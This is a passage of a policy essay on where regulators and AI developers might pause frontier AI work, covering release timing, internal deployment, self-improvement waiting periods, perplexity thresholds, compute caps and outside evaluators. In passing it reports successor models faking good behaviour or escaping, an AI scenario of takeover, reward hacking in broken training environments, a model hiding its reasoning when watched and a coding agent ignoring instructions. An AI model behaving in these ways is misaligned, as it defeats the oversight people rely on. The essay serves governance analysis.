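3. The company checks the successor before release. By then the successor may be able to fake good behaviour, outmanoeuvre the people who want to hold it back, or escape. Competition also gives the company a strong reason to release it.
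4. A check at release therefore comes too late. The company should have intervened before it let the first AI take over the research.

He illustrates this with *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from his group. In it, an AI called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds Agent-5, which has goals nobody intended. By December the heads of the company and the government defer to Agent-5, but its descendant does not kill anyone until 2030.

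Lifland also thinks that delaying a release does harm by widening the gap between the AI a company uses internally and the AI the public can use. A few people at one company get abilities that nobody else has. Legislators and the public prepare for the AI they can use, which is weaker than the AI already changing the company's research. Outsiders also lack tools that could help them judge evidence, coordinate with one another and do safety research. He therefore tentatively recommends that developers not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal deployment.

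He concedes that delaying release probably reduces catastrophic misuse in the short term. Over one to five years he finds the effect less clear, because public use reveals risks and lets more people work on defences. He considers having developers permanently keep their best models from the public, so that defenders always have better AI than attackers. But this would be expensive and take a lot of discipline, and a sudden release later could catch society unprepared. He also concedes that a release helps rivals, which shortens the leader's advantage and brings dangerous AI closer, but he guesses that the benefits of release are larger.

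The argument combines two claims that support different rules. The first, that a check at release may come too late, is convincing for an AI that could do most AI research by itself. But it supports a rule about internal use, because releasing such a model early would not stop the company from immediately handing its research over to the model. The case for early release depends on the second claim, that a wider gap leaves everyone outside the company weaker and less prepared.

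Developers can reduce part of that harm by publishing information. Anthropic described Mythos in a system card two months before the public could use a version of it, and OpenAI published mathematics by a model it was still withholding. These documents helped readers prepare for the models, although the companies chose what to disclose and readers could not use the models themselves. A delay also matters more when development is fast. If capabilities advance twice as quickly as before, as METR found inside Anthropic, a three-month hold conceals as much progress as a six-month hold used to.

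The harm from helping rivals may be larger than Lifland suggests, because Chinese developers gain so much by following American ones. But ChinaTalk notes that some of that help comes through leaks, published research and other channels that would stay open even if a model were not released. Someone who mainly fears a bioweapon or a Chinese lead could reasonably accept a wider gap. Lifland's argument is strongest for people who think the main danger comes from AI that builds its own successors.

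He also allows that delaying release might be a step toward delaying internal use. Anthropic's conduct fits this. It withheld Mythos in the spring, and by November it had also delayed an internal deployment and a pretraining run, but nobody outside the company can tell whether the first delay led to the others.

### Internal deployment

If the line is at internal deployment, a developer can train a model and test it in containment, but cannot give it real work until it meets a safety standard. METR has argued since 2025 that this stage needs attention, and Google DeepMind already reviews some large internal deployments. Amodei's proposed law would let the government block internal deployment as well as training and release, under a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions. Lifland expects disputes over these decisions because the science of risk assessment is immature.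 He still supports giving the government this power, since the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's interest against their own.

Amodei's proposal goes much further than a draft bill Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, which leaked in October. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask for a halt, and the department would have had to persuade a federal judge that a model posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A regulator would rarely have such strong evidence about a model still in the laboratory.

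This line would not have prevented the worst incidents of 2026, which happened during tests, and it does not stop anyone from stealing the weights. It could also slow some safety research that staff would otherwise automate with the new model. Lifland concedes that internal use may help a company learn whether a model is aligned (has the goals its developer intended), but he would prefer the company to learn this by using the model for less risky work than AI research.

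Developers would also need a way to tell a test from real use. If a researcher evaluating a new model asks it to repair the evaluation software, she is doing both. One workable sign is whether the company continues to rely on what the model produced. The repair counts as real use if it stays in the company's software after the test, and as an experiment if she discards it.

Outsiders cannot see any of this, and existing rules give them little help. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post by the blogger thezvi, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI has criticised the separate framework that Anthropic wrote to comply with SB 53, saying it contains no binding provisions on internal deployment.

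### Using a model to build its successor

The next possible line permits internal use but restricts one kind of work, improving the capabilities of later models. Amodei regards recursive self-improvement as a range of activities. At one end, companies have for years used AI to write code that filters training data. At the other, a model would build its successor without any human intervention or understanding, and that successor would do the same. He calls the second dangerous and thinks it may soon be possible. More than 1,300 employees of American frontier developers had already signed an open letter asking the government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*

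Amodei tries to draw a line between research and deployment with a waiting period. For 60 to 90 days, the law would bar anyone from using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic's 14-day trial exempts research on alignment, security and safety. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time, and that Amodei thinks even a short one prevents a new model from starting on the next generation immediately.

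A regulator can enforce a fixed waiting period after training without proving that a model is dangerous. It only has to know when the company finished training the model, whether the model is much more capable than earlier ones, and what staff did with it afterwards. Each of these could still cause disputes. Companies save many copies of a model during training, and the rule would have to cover those copies too. Otherwise, staff could use one before the waiting period began. The waiting period would also end on schedule even if safety researchers had learned nothing, unless the regulator extended it.

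A waiting period could also reduce the gap between internal and public models. Lifland thinks companies should publicly release models that can automate most AI research before using them for that research. A company could do this by selling its model during the wait. Rivals could then use the model to build their own successors, unless the rule also applied to them. Amodei's legal wording seems to cover every user, but Anthropic's voluntary rule covers only Anthropic, which relies on Fable's safeguards to limit what customers do.

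### Is better code testing capabilities research?

The exemption for safety research is hard to apply because one project can advance both safety and capabilities. For example, an engineer might want to use the new model during a waiting period to build a tool that automatically tests software.

She could describe this as safety research. The tool would find security flaws in the company's own systems and errors in the software that monitors its agents. It could also find faults in reinforcement learning environments, where a model learns to cheat if a test accepts wrong answers. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Amodei partly blamed Anthropic's failure to filter out broken training environments for incidents at the company that were like OpenAI's, though less serious.

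But the same tests can score the next model's attempts at programming. If they score more accurately, that model will learn to program better from the same amount of practice. Engineers will also find mistakes in their pretraining code sooner. When the tool repairs a broken environment, it can make the next model both more honest and more capable.

The company could classify the project in at least three ways:

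- By its purpose. The engineer wants to improve security, so the project is exempt. This is simple, but staff could describe a great deal of capabilities research in the same way.
- By its effects. The tool would help to make the successor more capable, so the project has to wait, and so do its benefits for security.
- By how staff use the result. The engineer may build the tool and use it to find security flaws, but nobody may use it in training the successor until the wait ends. This separates the benefits best, but someone has to keep track of the tool.

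With a 14-day wait, the strict second rule would delay the security work by only about two weeks. With a 90-day wait, it could leave serious flaws unfixed for months, while the loose first rule could exempt months of capabilities research. A law with a long wait would therefore need a much clearer definition than Anthropic needs for its trial.

### The start of pretraining

A rule against starting to pretrain a new model leaves researchers free to study and use every existing model. It also prevents theft or misuse of the new model, because that model does not exist yet. The AI Futures Project wants to go further and pause AI research and development as soon as possible, while the United States seeks an international agreement. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes the group's preferred plan, in which the United States and China temporarily pause frontier research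 together. Amodei, who rejects a general pause, would let the government block only the training runs it judged too dangerous.

Pretraining may be the right place for a line if it is the source of a model's most surprising abilities. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks it is the source. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he says pretraining creates abilities that are hard to predict, while later methods such as reinforcement learning draw out abilities the model already has.

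OpenAI's figures suggest that this later stage also matters a great deal. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's measure of pretraining improved very little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and from models that reason step by step. A rule against better pretraining would not have prevented most of that progress.

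The rule would also need a minimum size, because researchers pretrain small models all the time to test ideas. Anyone with access to a company's plans and computing records could probably spot a large training run, but from outside a data centre it looks much like ordinary customer use.

### Capability thresholds

Developers' frontier safety frameworks already use capability thresholds, and Amodei wants a regulator to block models that reach certain levels without matching improvements in safety. But it is difficult to define levels that different companies can measure in the same way. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal for federal rules gave far more detail on pre-empting state laws than on threshold definitions, measurement methods or the institutions that would assess models.

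Pachocki proposed a common measure on 22 November 2026. In September he had written that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, and had hoped for voluntary slowdowns until the industry shared safety standards, as Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, records. His measure is the perplexity of a base model, and OpenAI reports its logarithm:

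$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

*N* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in a test text, and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower *L* means better predictions. The table converts each of Pachocki's figures into a typical probability for the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability Pachocki associates with it |
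|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37 per cent | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40 per cent | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | About 0.76 | 47 per cent | Groundbreaking mathematics |
| Expected next stage | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50 per cent | Unknown |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a specific milestone. His example of such a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Today's monitors are becoming less dependable. Rodriguez reports that Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it someone was reading it.

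Perplexity has a practical advantage over most tests of dangerous abilities because engineers can measure it throughout pretraining, so a company could see a limit approaching and stop. A METR employee whom Zvi quotes thinks perplexity may also be a better basis for limits than computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

But the score is a poor guide to which abilities will appear. Pachocki does not know what the next stage will bring and acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes models much more capable without lowering their perplexity. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still make its models far more dangerous.

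Comparing companies would be difficult too. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, so nobody else can repeat the test without a copy of that code. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, which changes the score. Pachocki thinks developers could find comparable measures if they were open with one another, but PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that he set no first limit or date. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that he also does not specify how anyone would measure the safety milestone or who would verify it.

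Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends vague early commitments as rough versions that companies can try and then improve, since mature methods might take decades. He suggests judging developers partly by how often they revise their policies and whether they settle the open questions.

A developer can also drop a promise when it revises its policy. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards, including the early-warning tests for it, before training models that needed the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released a model under the third level without those detailed tests. Anthropic replied that it had replaced the 2023 policy and that its current one defined capability thresholds for the fourth level. It had published the change,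 but its main version history didn't mention dropping the original promise. A good reason to want a shared threshold is that a developer can't easily change it alone.

### Safety cases or a cap on computing power?

When a model reaches a threshold, someone still has to decide whether it is safe enough to continue. One popular proposal would require the company to present a safety case and stop if outside auditors found it unconvincing. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's objections. Nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a dangerously capable model is safe, so auditors would have to rely on disputed judgements while companies pressed them to approve. Unsafe development could then continue with official approval.

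Westover also thinks safety cases would slow companies too late. He compares the plan to driving toward a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes may not work as well as the driver expects. Someone could also steal a company's training methods before it had built any model that needed a safety case.

His group would rather limit the resources for capabilities research now. As a temporary measure, Westover suggests banning the use of models less than six months old for AI research, or capping computing power for that research at somewhere between zero and 10 per cent of the level at the end of 2026. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to check a cap:

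1. The company records every job on its chips, with details such as who ran it, for how long and with which model.
2. AI systems and people sort the jobs into capabilities research and other work.
3. The company publishes the totals, and an independent auditor verifies them.

In their example, a company uses 64 per cent of its computing power for capabilities research and 19 per cent for serving customers. A slower company uses 19 per cent for capabilities research and 51 per cent for customers, while the share for safety and other research that adds little to capabilities rises from 4 to 11 per cent. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think this is probably too little to prevent a takeover, so they want governments to use the year to agree on something more lasting.

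The code-testing tool is a problem under a cap too. Larsen and Dean would count a job as capabilities research if it makes AI more capable at all, even if it also improves safety, and they admit that many cases are borderline. But one wrong decision matters less under a cap. During a waiting period, a company can use its newest model without limit on a misclassified project, whereas under a cap the project gains only the computing power it consumes.

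The cap does not restrict scientific research that uses AI, and it could give customers more computing power. However, it does not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model or letting someone steal one, so other safeguards would still be necessary. It would also slow research that turned out to be harmless. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warn that slowing AI could delay new cures and other large benefits. They would prepare for a possible slowdown now, through policies that would do little harm if the danger proved smaller than expected, and decide later whether to slow down. Westover thinks the incidents of 2026 already justify slowing down. The disagreement is mostly about how much evidence of danger a government needs before it acts.

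### Who could check?

Outsiders can see whether a company has made a model generally available, but the company may hold the only evidence that it has restrained itself at other stages. Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot check Anthropic's delays, and that Anthropic itself decides when its security is good enough to resume pretraining. The blog's author compares the waiting period to the written rules he gives his coding agents. One agent twice ignored an instruction in capital letters. He trusts limits that software enforces. Anthropic could use software to block capabilities projects from running a new model until a set date, although staff would still have to label the projects honestly.

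The main reply to this objection is to place evaluators inside the company. Amodei proposed in September that they have desks, badges, company computers and about as much access as the internal teams that assess risk. They could talk to employees and publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not findings that merely made it look bad. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* also reports that he wants them to examine the training process as well as finished models, and to check whether a company follows the practices it claims to.

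Such evaluators could answer much of the objection. To check the 14 days, they would need the date training ended, a record of every job that used the model, and enough detail to judge whether the exempt jobs were safety research. Larsen and Dean's system would collect most of this. The evaluators could also read earlier planning documents to check whether Anthropic had intended to start pretraining in November.

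Anthropic has begun working with METR on these terms, but Zvi says that developers have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Anthropic's redactions in METR's November report show how this can limit what the public learns. Amodei compares the evaluators to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff, but supervisors have legal powers, whereas METR depends on Anthropic's permission. His proposed law would require frontier companies to admit evaluators. It would need to let the evaluators see trade secrets under a duty of confidentiality, or companies could claim trade secrecy to hide the records that show whether they waited.

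Checking a foreign rival is harder still. Amodei has compared a speed limit on self-improvement to the SALT treaties, which limited nuclear missiles. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that satellites could count missiles, while a data centre training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. It also notes that the 1963 nuclear test ban treaty covered tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. An AI treaty modelled on it would restrict only what both sides could observe. To cover internal research, governments would have to let inspectors or monitoring equipment into their data centres.
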